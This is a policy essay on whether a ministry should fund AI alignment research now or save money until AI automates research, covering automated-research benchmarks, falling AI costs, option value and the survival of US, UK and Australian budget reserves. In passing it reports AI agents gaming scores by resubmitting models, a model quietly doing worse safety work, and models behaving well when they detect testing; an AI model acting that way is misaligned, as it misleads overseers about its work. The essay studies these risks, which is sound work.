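Training methods have also lasted, in that later work builds on them. Chen and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, and the agents relied heavily on papers people had already written. For sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user's beliefs, 98 per cent of the agents' methods built on one approach from 2023. Without an initial literature review, the agents achieved 20.7 per cent of the possible improvement, down from 29.4 per cent, although the researchers ran each version only once.

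Questions and general methods seem to keep their value better than measurements of a particular model, but this is a guess from a few cases, and people remember the old papers that turned out well. A funder could check it by choosing 40 alignment results from 2023 at random and asking reviewers whether each had been used on a model released in 2025. If 25 had been, the loss would be 37.5 per cent over two years, or about 21 per cent a year. Separate figures for theory, training methods and tests would show which can wait.

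That shows how fast old work decays, but not whether the problems are getting clearer. One way to measure clarity is to see how often experts agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals. At first, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53 per cent of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68 per cent among the judgements they were strongly confident in. A ministry could put the same proposals to a similar panel each year. If agreement stays flat, waiting is not making the problems clearer.

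It may well stay flat, because someone has to define what to improve. The agents that Chen and colleagues built could improve only what a benchmark measured, and people had written those benchmarks in earlier years. HarmBench, which tests whether a model gives in to requests for harmful help, dates from 2024. If every funder had spent 2024 waiting for AI to make research cheap, AI agents in 2026 would have had much less to work on.

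The post *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* goes further, arguing that even a hopelessly unfinished research agenda could be valuable, because people can hand it to later AI systems and direct them to questions they might otherwise neglect. Readers reasonably objected that the systems will never pursue the agenda if the people who control the computing power don't take it seriously, and that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas. One reader thought that the early arrival of advanced AI would still cut the value of such work by a factor of about ten. The argument seems right about work that clarifies a question, but rather weak as a defence of anything a theorist already wants to do.

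For a ministry, the value of waiting depends largely on who else is funding the research. A small funder can let others define the problems, then use their results in 2029. It can't do that in a subject where it would be the main funder, because without its money there would be no results to use.

### More capable models to study

Researchers cannot study a failure that no present model shows. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new in the most advanced models or were too minor in weaker ones for anyone to build one. For research on these failures, access to a later model could be worth more than any amount of work on an earlier one, but it may add nothing to a mathematical proof about a training procedure.

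However, a researcher the ministry hires now will also be able to use the 2029 models in 2029. Better models are therefore a reason to postpone particular experiments, but hardly to postpone salaries. A grant can fund staff from the start and reserve most of its computing budget for later years.

To estimate the gain from waiting, a funder can ask for the same experiment on models released in, say, 2024, 2025 and 2026. If the conclusion holds each time, a fourth model will probably not change much. If it keeps reversing, the funder is paying for facts about individual models and should wait or fund a different question. Chen and colleagues ran a version of this test by taking methods that agents had developed on models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and applying them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains held, which is encouraging, but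 the jump to the largest commercial models is much bigger. They also found that methods tuned on only one benchmark did not generalise, so a funder should ask for results on several.

Better models can also make research harder, which people who recommend waiting tend to leave out. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect more capable systems to produce more complicated work and misbehave in more ways, which would give people more to check and make checking harder. Some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, so each test for them would need many long, expensive runs. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave well because of it. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a post by a member of the AI safety company Apollo Research, therefore recommends developing ways to measure and limit that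 awareness before relying on the tests. For research on honesty in particular, a pound spent in 2029 could easily buy less than a pound spent now.

### What AI research labour can already do

Cheaper research labour is the gain from waiting with the most dramatic numbers. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems design experiments. They wrote eight research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The system under test proposed an experiment, and a separate coding agent wrote the program, ran it and reported the result. The system then decided what to try next. Every run had up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. The coding agent was always the same, so differences in the results came mainly from which experiments the systems chose and what conclusions they drew.

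Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each task, worked with the same coding agent and limits. The best human attempt on each task became the standard. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach some score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' standard, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 a run, against $9,123 for the experts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

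Extending that line for two years gives eight doublings, which would make AI researchers 256 times as efficient as they are now. But the confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so the gain could be anywhere from 28 times to almost 18,000 times, which is too wide a range to plan a budget around. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of the final results, regardless of the computing used. On that measure the leading models doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, or about threefold in two years. A ministry that wants better answers more than it wants to save chip-hours should probably start from the slower trend.

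The tasks also suited AI because each came with a quick and reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained an essential component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't produce one either, so this result reflects the limits of 40-hour projects as much as the limits of AI.

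Chen and colleagues tested work closer to what an alignment research grant would pay for. Teams of five AI agents tried to reduce one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours, by changing how a small model was trained. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose a method in up to eight hours. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

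The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues admit. People had one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, whose model they were testing. Even so, the gap between $4 and $150 is large enough to leave plenty of room for error.

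### How much a falling price is worth

The price of AI work is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $0.30 a question. Within 18 months, it cost $0.0004.

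The fall slows from 66 per cent a quarter when a level of performance is first reached to 32 per cent two years later. One reader of the article pointed out that some of the fall may also come from investors covering the AI companies' losses. Another doubted that the cost of finished work was falling nearly as fast, since it includes failed attempts and paying someone to check the result.

That last objection matters a lot for a research budget. Suppose that AI work makes up a share *a* of a project's cost at today's prices, and that its price then falls by a factor of *f*. The same money later buys this many times as much research:

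gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *a* + *a*/*f*)

With a thirteenfold fall each year, the gain looks like this:

| Share of cost that is AI work | After one year | After two years | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.86 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.82 | 4.88 | 5 |

Almost all of the gain from waiting comes in the first year, and the cost of the people on the project limits that gain. If people account for half the project's cost, even free AI work would only double the research the money buys.

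Most of the saving comes when AI first becomes able to do a task. At the prices Chen and colleagues give, replacing an hour of a researcher's time with an hour of an agent's saves $146. A further thirteenfold fall in the agent's price would save less than $4 more. So if AI can already do the work, a ministry should buy it now. Waiting is worthwhile when AI is likely to learn to do much more of the project within a year or two, or when the project could use almost unlimited amounts of AI work.

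### Which research stays expensive

Africa divides alignment research into four kinds of task. The easiest to automate is work with a clear specification, such as running a known test on a new model. Africa expected AI to take over nearly all of this within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. Open-ended technical work within an established field, such as designing a new test for sycophancy, comes next. Formalisation, or turning a vague worry into a precise question, is harder. AI can suggest twenty versions, but a person still has to recognise the one that captures the worry. Africa expected AI to make people perhaps twice as productive at this, with no larger jump before about September 2027. Judging which research directions matter would probably be the last to be automated.

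The resulting advice is to stop funding people mainly to implement things and to pay for senior researchers with good judgement. Africa calls the numerical evidence on formalisation thin. The study by Baig and colleagues, which came out five months later, adds a little. They built a test from 92 pairs of research proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another's choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Most models did little better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points, but the gap between the best model and the researchers fits Africa's forecast.

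These results seem to conflict only if one treats research as a single skill:

| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Designing experiments on a set problem with a quick score | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
| Chen and colleagues | Finding training methods for failures that already have benchmarks | Agents beat one-attempt human ideas on all seven failures compared |
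| Roodman and Bye | Answering questions in maths, science and games | Cost of a given score falls thirteenfold a year |
| Baig and colleagues | Choosing between research proposals | Best model 60%, researchers 77% |
| Africa | Turning a vague worry into a precise question | Forecast of about twofold help until September 2027 |

It is not yet safe to hand even ordinary professional work over to AI completely. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its general index of AI capability, on its own staff's tasks. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

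A funder can estimate the share for its own grants by taking ten finished projects, dividing their costs among Africa's four kinds of task, and having current AI systems redo a sample of each kind. Reviewers then grade the results without knowing who produced them, and the funder counts the hours people spent on instructions and checking. By repeating this every six months, the funder can see how quickly *a* is rising, which is more useful than tracking falling prices.

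### Errors that cheap labour could multiply

Cheap research is worth little if nobody can tell whether it is right. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. AI systems rewarded in training for convincing work will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

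More studies don't solve this, because studies by copies of the same model share the same blind spots. By a standard statistical formula, *n* studies that are all correlated with one another by *r* carry as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred studies are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 5. Bowkis and colleagues give no figure for the correlation, so 0.2 is only an illustration. But with any positive correlation, a hundred times as many AI-written papers would give a ministry less than a hundred times as much information.

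Carlsmith is more optimistic about research that experiments can check, and thinks it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of judging. AI systems could do a great deal of it and use the results to improve ways of checking the rest. That seems plausible to me as far as it goes, but it

 still leaves people to decide what the experiments mean for the next, more capable system.

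AI may also speed up capabilities research before it speeds up safety research. One forecast scores five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on how easily AI could speed them up. It uses seven factors, including the quality of feedback and the need for original ideas. Capabilities research averages 6.5 out of 10 and safety research 5.2, so the forecast expects most capabilities areas to reach a tenfold speed-up first. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.0. The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and chose the weights by judgement, so the scores are very rough. A critic replied that capabilities researchers will soon need to test systems on tasks that take weeks, while much alignment work can still use short ones.

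If the forecast is even roughly right, though, the development that makes alignment research cheap will also bring the arrival date closer. A ministry that holds its money until 2029 for a tenfold gain could then have only a few months to use it.

### Preparing for automated research

Carlsmith also lists practical obstacles that could stop people from automating alignment research even with capable and cooperative AI systems:

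- Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of good work for a system to learn from and few experts to correct it.
- AI does best at tasks on which people have done a lot of tedious preparation, such as building the right tools and fixing what breaks.
- Systems that are good enough may arrive too late to do all the work that is needed.
- Companies and governments may not give the work enough computing, staff or money.

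Carlsmith's only answer is that people have to do the work and make the time. A budget holder can save money to pay for computing later. But money held until 2029 can't pay for the examples and tools that researchers should have been building since 2026, and it can't buy time at all.

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* suggests what to prepare: tests and procedures into which researchers can plug each new model, measures of progress that are hard to game, and written proposals ready to hand to AI systems. According to the post, later systems will probably make almost all of this preparation obsolete. The aim is to gain a head start of a few months or years, so that each generation of AI can help with the safety of the next. The case for funding this is much stronger if AI that can help with safety research will arrive soon.

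A more ambitious proposal from Apollo Research, representing only its author's views, would have funders offer grants that grow to more than $100 million. A team might first get $5 million for a year, including $3 million for computing, to show that spending more on an automated method produces more safety by some agreed measure. If it succeeds, it gets $14 million to extend the result, and then $108 million, of which $100 million pays for running the method at scale. The last two grants could be only months apart. The stated reason for announcing the whole sequence now is that funders have been so cautious that able people don't bother to design anything that could use $100 million.

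The proposal's obvious weakness is its measure, because a team with $100 million at stake and its AI agents will find ways to raise the number. The proposal accepts this risk and would stop any programme whose measure had become meaningless. It also names monitoring as a leading candidate for such grants, and it was written by someone whose company builds a monitoring product. The final grant alone would be three times the Alignment Project's whole budget. A ministry could reasonably pay for several of the $5 million stages now to learn whether anything scales, but it has no good reason yet to set aside $108 million for each programme.

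### What it is worth to choose later

Those first-stage grants produce information, and a simple example shows how much it can be worth. A ministry has £12 million to spend on two research directions, A and B. In two years it will learn which one is useless, but for now each is equally likely to be. Every £1 million spent today produces one unit of value if it goes to the useful direction and nothing otherwise. Money spent in two years produces 80 per cent as much value on average, because there is a one-in-five chance that the results will come too late.

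If the ministry funds both research directions now, £6 million goes to the useful one and produces 6 units. If it first runs a £1 million trial of each, it learns which one works and puts the remaining £10 million into that. The trial of the useful direction produces 1 unit and the later money produces 8, for a total of 9.

Option value is the gain from being able to choose after learning something. If the ministry had run the same trials but promised to split the £10 million equally whatever the results, it would have got 1 + 4 = 5 units. Being able to choose is therefore worth 4 units, as much as £4 million spent today on a direction the ministry already knew was right.

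Waiting without a trial produces 9.6 units if someone else has found the answer by then. If nobody has, the ministry must split its money and gets 4.8 units. Waiting therefore beats the trials only if the chance of someone else finding the answer is above 87.5 per cent. The chance might be that high for a question that the next generation of models will settle for everybody, but this is very unlikely for a direction that nobody else funds. The estimate for waiting also assumes that the useful direction could absorb £12 million at once, after two years in which the ministry has trained no one to work on it.

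The trials beat funding both directions now if they identify the right one more than 62.5 per cent of the time. Their advantage shrinks if money spent on the useless direction has some lasting value, such as training people who can move to the other one. If 30 per cent of the money's value is kept, funding both now produces 7.8 units and the trials produce 9.3.

The result is most sensitive to what happens to the money in the meantime. The example so far assumes that the ministry will certainly still have its £10 million. If there is only a 60 per cent chance of that, later money keeps 48 per cent of its value instead of 80:

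| Choice | Ministry certain to keep the money | 60% chance of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Fund both now | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Trial of each, then choose | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| Wait, and someone else finds the answer | 9.6 | 5.8 |
| Wait, and nobody does | 4.8 | 2.9 |

At those odds the ministry does slightly better to fund both directions immediately, even though it knows that half the money will be wasted.

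## Checking whether a government can keep money for later

Whether 60 per cent is realistic depends on the legal form of the money and who controls it. A government can cancel a reserve, spend it on something else, or release it too late to be useful. Any of these would leave a ministry without the reserve money when it needs it for alignment research in 2029, but only a cancellation appears in the accounts as a cut.

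### Who can undo each kind of reserve

A US agency has five years after a one-year appropriation ends to pay the grants it signed with that money. Congress can also provide multi-year money, which an agency has two or more years to commit, or no-year money, which stays available until the agency has spent it. With an advance appropriation, Congress votes now for money that an agency will receive in later years. The next Congress can still pass a law cancelling or moving any of this money that is uncommitted.

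Mandatory funding comes from a standing law and arrives each year without a new vote, which protects it when Congress can't agree on a budget. But official forecasts include the money for years ahead, so Congress can cut it and count the savings toward something else. An endowment is money that the government gives to a separate body, which invests it and spends the income or the capital.

Congress often appropriates one large sum and describes how to divide it in a committee report. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, explained in *Department of Health and Human Services*, a legal decision from October 2026, that such a description does not bind an agency unless the appropriation itself incorporates it. To reserve $20 million for alignment, Congress therefore has to put the sum in the law, not only in a committee report.

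Britain has fewer ways to hold money. A Spending Review settlement is only a plan agreed inside government, and a new chancellor can reopen it. Parliament still votes the money one year at a time. A department that expects to underspend can ask the Treasury to move a small percentage of its budget into the following year, but it can't build up a balance by doing this repeatedly. An earlier scheme let departments accumulate unspent entitlements, but the Treasury abolished both the scheme and the accumulated entitlements in the 2010 Spending Review. Treasury rules also discourage departments from paying out money before the recipient needs it, so a ministry normally needs the Treasury's consent before creating an endowment.

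| Form | How long it lasts | Who can undo it before anyone signs a grant |
|---|---|---|
| US annual appropriation | One fiscal year | Congress by law, or the agency by failing to commit it |
| US multi-year appropriation | The years stated | The same, but with more time to put a delay right |
| US no-year appropriation | Until spent | Congress by law; the executive can delay it |
| US advance appropriation | Starts in a later year | Congress by law, before or after it starts |
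| US mandatory funding | As long as the law stands | Congress, by amending the law |
| Endowment | As long as the capital lasts | The legislature, usually with a special law |
| UK Spending Review settlement | Usually three or four years | The Treasury, at any fiscal event |
| UK carry-forward | One year | The Treasury |

### Five reserves and what happened to them

The closest American precedent for an alignment reserve is Project BioShield, which Congress set up after the 2001 terrorist attacks to buy vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Because companies would not develop these products without a customer, Congress appropriated $5.593 billion in advance for fiscal years 2004 to 2013. The health department could sign contracts for products that were up to ten years from completion.

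The health department committed about $3.3 billion of this. Congress removed the other $2.291 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *The Project BioShield Act*. It cancelled only $25 million of that outright and moved the rest to other programmes: $1.825 billion to advanced development of the same kinds of products, $304 million to basic research on infectious diseases and $137 million to preparing for pandemic flu.

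So the share of the reserve that survived depends on what counts as survival:

| What counts as survival | Share of the $5.593 billion |
|---|---|
| The government still spends the money on something | 99.6% |
| The money goes to buying or developing these products | 92% |
| The money goes to buying them, as Congress first specified | 59% |

Congress took almost nothing from the fund in the first five years, then made large transfers out of it every year from fiscal 2009 on. By then the fund had become an obvious source of money, because the department was committing an average of $330 million a year from a reserve that would have allowed $560 million. One of its largest contracts, worth $879 million for a new anthrax vaccine, had fallen through in 2006 when the company missed a milestone.

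BioShield could pay for finished or nearly finished products, but too few existed, and most of the money Congress moved went into developing more. A ministry that holds money until alignment problems are better defined could face a similar shortage. If nobody has paid for the trials and training that make large projects possible, there may be too few such projects to fund from its reserve in 2029.

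The Prevention and Public Health Fund did about as badly, although its money was mandatory. In the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Congress promised it $15 billion over ten years and $2 billion a year after that. In 2012 Congress cut $6.25 billion from the following nine years, to help avoid a reduction in Medicare's payments to doctors. In 2016 it cut another $3.5 billion from later years. These two cuts left about $9 billion for the first ten years, or 60 per cent of the promised amount, not counting automatic budget cuts, which reduced it further.

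The second of those laws, the 21st Century Cures Act, used the prevention money to help pay for a reserve of its own. It set out $4.8 billion over the ten years to 2026 for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Congress still had to approve the money each year, and did so in full at least up to 2024. However, the scheduled amount fell from about $1.1 billion in 2023 to $407 million in 2024, and Congress did not make up the difference from the ordinary budget. The BRAIN Initiative, a neuroscience programme that had come to depend on the scheduled money, lost about 40 per cent of its funding in a single year. Some of the capacity built with the reserve was probably lost, even though the reserve itself survived.

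Australia holds money for medical research in an investment fund created by the Medical Research Future Fund Act of 2015. The fund reached its target of A$20 billion in 2020, and governments of both main parties have since kept it. The board that manages Australia's sovereign wealth invests the capital, and health ministers decide which research to support. Since 2022, they have been able to draw up to A$650 million a year, about 3 per cent of the target.

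Nesta, a British innovation agency, moved furthest from government. Parliament created it in 1998, and the National Lottery funded its £250 million endowment. The government decided to make Nesta independent in its 2010 review of public bodies. Since 2012 Nesta has been a charity with its endowment in a trust, so it has no line in the government's budget that a minister could cut to save money.

The two funds that kept their capital each held it as investments under its own law or trust, with a board to look after it, and neither appeared in a department's accounts as money that officials had failed to spend. The Cures Act reserve had none of these protections. It probably survived because it was designated for popular causes such as cancer research, because large majorities of both parties had voted for it, and because Congress released it in yearly amounts that NIH could use at once. It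 therefore never had a large idle balance that could be taken, whereas BioShield had one for years.

The Australian arrangement would suit alignment badly, though. At 3 per cent a year, a £100 million endowment pays out £3 million annually. If the arrival date is 2032, most of the capital will still be unspent when it stops being useful. An alignment endowment would need permission to spend its capital within a few years, rules on when to do so, and trustees willing to spend all of it.

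### Cancelling money by running out the clock

Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a US president who does not want to spend money Congress has approved can ask Congress to rescind it, and can freeze it for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the agency has to release the money. In July 2025 President Trump signed a law that cancelled roughly $9 billion in this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025), this was the first time since 1992 that a president had used the procedure to get a rescission bill passed.

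A pocket rescission uses the same procedure very late in the fiscal year. On August 28, 2025, the president asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid that would expire at the end of September. Only 33 days remained, so the money would expire before the freeze ended. According to the Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026), with this timing the agency loses the money if Congress does nothing, instead of getting it back.

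GAO and the White House budget office read the 1974 law differently. GAO cites the requirement that money "shall be made available for obligation" unless Congress rescinds it. An agency can't commit money that has expired, so in GAO's view the president must release it while there is still time to use it. The budget office replies that the law sets a period of 45 days and doesn't require an earlier release. It adds that another part of the law bars the president from delaying spending beyond the end of the year, and that Congress left this restriction out of the part on rescissions. GAO's reading seems more natural, since it is hard to see why Congress would require its consent to cancel funds but let the president avoid that requirement by holding the money until it expires.

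However, a recipient can't rely on having the better argument. A district court ordered the administration to commit the foreign aid money, but the Supreme Court suspended that order on September 26, 2025, four days before the money expired. According to a summary for congressional staff by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2025), the Court's main reason was that the administration had made a sufficient case that the 1974 law prevents recipients of the money from suing under it. The head of GAO can still sue. The ruling was provisional, and the president's authority over foreign affairs weighed heavily in it, according to an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending approved*.

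On September 25, 2026, five days before the end of the fiscal year and with the House away until November, the president used the same method again, this time on $810 million in domestic spending, mostly for services to refugees and migrant children. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), published four days later, counted 11 affected accounts and again concluded that the president could not hold the money past its expiry. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, expected the courts to make the final decision.

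These sums are a tiny part of federal spending, and none of the money was for AI. Budget holders can guard against the method because it works only on uncommitted money that is about to expire. An agency with a one-year appropriation can protect the money by signing its grants before August. No-year money is safe from this method because a 45-day freeze doesn't make it expire. Congress could also change the rule for all agencies. Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, has proposed requiring the budget office to release money at least 90 days before it expires, which for most accounts would mean by early July. The Congressional Research Service describes another option, which is to record frozen money as committed so that it can't lapse.

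Designating money as emergency spending can also make it easier to cancel. Congress gave this designation to $234 million for the construction of research facilities in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) explains that the president decided the money was not for a real emergency and cancelled it. The designation allowed him to do so without a vote. A ministry that hopes to get alignment money through as an emergency measure should check who has the power to decide that there is no emergency.

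### Signed grants and uncommitted money

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest federal funder of university research in computer science, has recently lost money of both kinds. In 2025 the administration began cancelling grants that NSF had already signed. By November 2025 it had ended nearly 2,000 of them midway, and NSF had reinstated 420, according to figures from the tracking group Grant Witness in The Guardian (2025). A judge had just allowed more than $1 billion of cuts to stand while the case continued. By June 2026 the grants that were still cancelled had $762 million left unpaid, according to Grant Witness' *NSF grant data update* (2026).

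If a typical NSF grant lasts three years, the cancellations affected about 6 per cent of the grants running at the time, or 5 per cent after the reinstatements. NSF made an average of about 11,380 awards a year from 2021 to 2024, according to the AAU, an association of research universities, so some 34,000 would have been running at any time. The three-year figure is an assumption, but the share would stay below 10 per cent even if grants lasted only two years.

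Uncommitted money did worse. During fiscal 2026 NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). NSF also made fewer new grants, with 6,200 awards by mid-September, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that, according to Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026) in Inside Higher Ed.

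NSF still has the $1.4 billion because its funding lasts longer than one year, so it did not have to return the unspent part to the Treasury in September. But NSF's spokesperson said the agency had moved the money to priorities of its own that fit the administration's wider plans, and two people who spoke to the New York Times named AI and quantum computing among the intended uses, as summarised in UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*. Some of the money may even reach alignment researchers, but a biologist who expected a grant in 2026 has lost it. Longer-lived funding is harder to cancel but just as easy to redirect, so an alignment reserve in a broad account could disappear in the same way under a government with other priorities.

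A government can still cancel a grant after signing it. Records that FedScoop obtained from an advocacy group show that the White House sent a list of misinformation research grants to end to an official from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* also reported that this official apparently recommended ending grants from programmes that Congress had required by law. The cancellations were therefore far from random, and the risk was much higher than 5 per cent for researchers whose subject had become a political target and probably lower for those working on uncontroversial subjects.

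The government can suspend a grant even after a court has restored it. In April 2026 it suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, including two that it had cancelled in 2025 and a court had restored. Grant Witness (2026) warned that suspensions do not appear in public grant records because they are not final decisions. Any count of cancelled grants is therefore too low.

Still, a signed grant has a named recipient with a contract, a university with lawyers, and often a member of Congress who will ask questions. An applicant who never got a grant has lost just as much research but usually has no legal claim. That difference is probably the main reason the money in signed grants did better.

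An agency also needs people to sign the grants. At the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a small health research funder, the administration dismissed the staff who handled grants. The agency then failed to spend $78 million of its 2025 money, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*. GAO found that the department had broken the law, but not until a year after that fiscal year ended. A government could cancel an alignment programme in the same way, by dismissing the few people who handle its grants.

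The record at NIH is better. The administration asked for a 41 per cent cut for 2026, but Congress kept the budget roughly level. NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026) reported that the agency ran 44 days behind its usual pace in 2025 and 42 days behind in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. It still committed all its money by the end of both years, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges. But it made fewer awards and made them later, and laboratories cut staff and took fewer graduate students while they waited. A field as small as alignment could lose a good part of its next cohort to a similar delay.

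A budget request is a poor guide to what will happen. For 2026 the administration sought $3.9 billion for NSF, a cut of 57 per cent, and Congress provided about $8.8 billion. For 2027 it has asked for $4.0 billion, a cut of 55 per cent. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) discusses this cut alongside the administration's new programmes for using AI in science. According to the House Science Committee, the same request would more than halve NIST's budget but increase funding for its AI centre. Congress rejected most of the cuts for 2026 and may do so again. But the $1.4 billion that NSF withheld was part of the money Congress had provided for 2026.

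### The rush at the end of the year

If an agency loses whatever it hasn't committed by September 30, it has a strong reason to spend the money, even on something poor. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) tested whether this happens, using records of American federal contracts from 2004 to 2009. Almost 9 per cent of contract spending came in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

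Liebman and Mahoney also checked the quality of what agencies bought in the late rush, since agencies might have been holding money back for emergencies and then spending it on useful things. They used a government database in which officials rated several hundred large information technology projects. Projects that agencies contracted for in the last week of the year were between 2.2 and 5.6 times more likely to have a below-average rating, depending on how the researchers adjusted for differences between projects. The Justice Department, which had special permission to keep unspent money for later technology projects, did not show the same fall in quality at the end of the year.

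This is good evidence that deadlines waste money, but it concerns contracts for goods and services. Research grants go through expert review, which limits how much an official can sign in a week. But a funder under pressure can still approve weak proposals that reviewers have already seen, or add money to existing grants without asking what it's for. In the alignment field, where the last few million pounds of a budget may already be hard to spend well, such rushed spending could easily cancel out the benefit of spending early.

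Liebman and Mahoney favour letting agencies keep what they don't spend. According to Chicago Booth's account of the research, this works only if the legislature leaves the saved money alone and doesn't cut the next budget to match. Otherwise, an official who saves £2 million faces a £2 million cut. British departments lost their accumulated entitlements to unspent money this way in 2010.

A funder that can't carry money forward can still prepare for the year-end deadline by ranking the proposals it has refused and agreeing in advance which ones it would fund if money became available. The Alignment Project had 41 such proposals after its first round. With a ranked list, a funder can commit a late £5 million to projects its reviewers have already compared. It should also write down how far down the list it would go before it would rather lose the money, because nobody will want to make that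 decision in the last week of the year.

### Estimating the chance that held money survives

To use this record in a budget, a ministry needs at least a rough survival rate, and it should first decide what counts as survival. For alignment, it makes sense to use a strict definition, under which a reserve survives only if the money is still available for alignment research in the year the ministry plans to spend it. By a similar definition, the five reserves did as follows.

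| Reserve | Form | Period | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project BioShield | Advance appropriation | 2004–2013 | 59% |
| Prevention and Public Health Fund | Mandatory | 2010–2019 | 60% |
| 21st Century Cures Act money | Scheduled, with a yearly vote | 2017–2024 | 100% |
| Medical Research Future Fund | Investment fund | Since 2015 | 100% |
| Nesta | Endowment | Since 1998 | 100% |

The average survival rate is 84 per cent over roughly ten years. But an American agency that can't create an endowment should leave out the last two cases, which lowers the average to 73 per cent. If a reserve loses the same fraction every year, that rate means losing about 3 per cent a year, so 91 per cent would be left after three years.

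More recent evidence is much less reassuring. If uncommitted money disappears at the rate NSF withheld it in 2026, a fifth each year, only 51 per cent is left after three years. Signed grants that lose 5 per cent a year keep 86 per cent over the same period. A ministry could therefore have anywhere from 51 to 91 per cent of its reserve left after three years, depending on whether those years more closely resemble 2026 or the decade after 2004.

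Five cases can establish little about how often reserves keep their money. If a reserve counts as a success only when it kept everything, three of the five succeeded. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a standard way to avoid overconfidence with so few cases, gives an estimate of four out of seven, or 57 per cent. The same method gives a 90 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 27 and 85 per cent. Counting the American fund BioShield as a success, because its transfers to product development kept the money close to its purpose, would raise the estimate by 14 points to 71 per cent.

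Even that range is too narrow. All five reserves are well known, and small funds that a finance ministry absorbs early are rarely written about. The cases also affected one another, as when Congress took money from the prevention fund to pay for the Cures Act. All five are larger than any likely alignment reserve, and a smaller fund could be safer because it attracts less attention from people looking for savings, or less safe because it has fewer people to defend it. Losses are also uneven over time. BioShield was almost untouched for five years, so a three-year reserve with the same history would have survived nearly intact.

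A ministry can improve on these figures without much work. It should ask its national audit office or parliamentary library for a list of all the country's research reserves of the same legal form from the past thirty years, including those that failed early. For each one, it should record what share of the money was still available for its purpose after three years. Twenty cases would narrow the range considerably. The ministry should then adjust the result for the present government's behaviour and for how long public attention to AI is likely to last.

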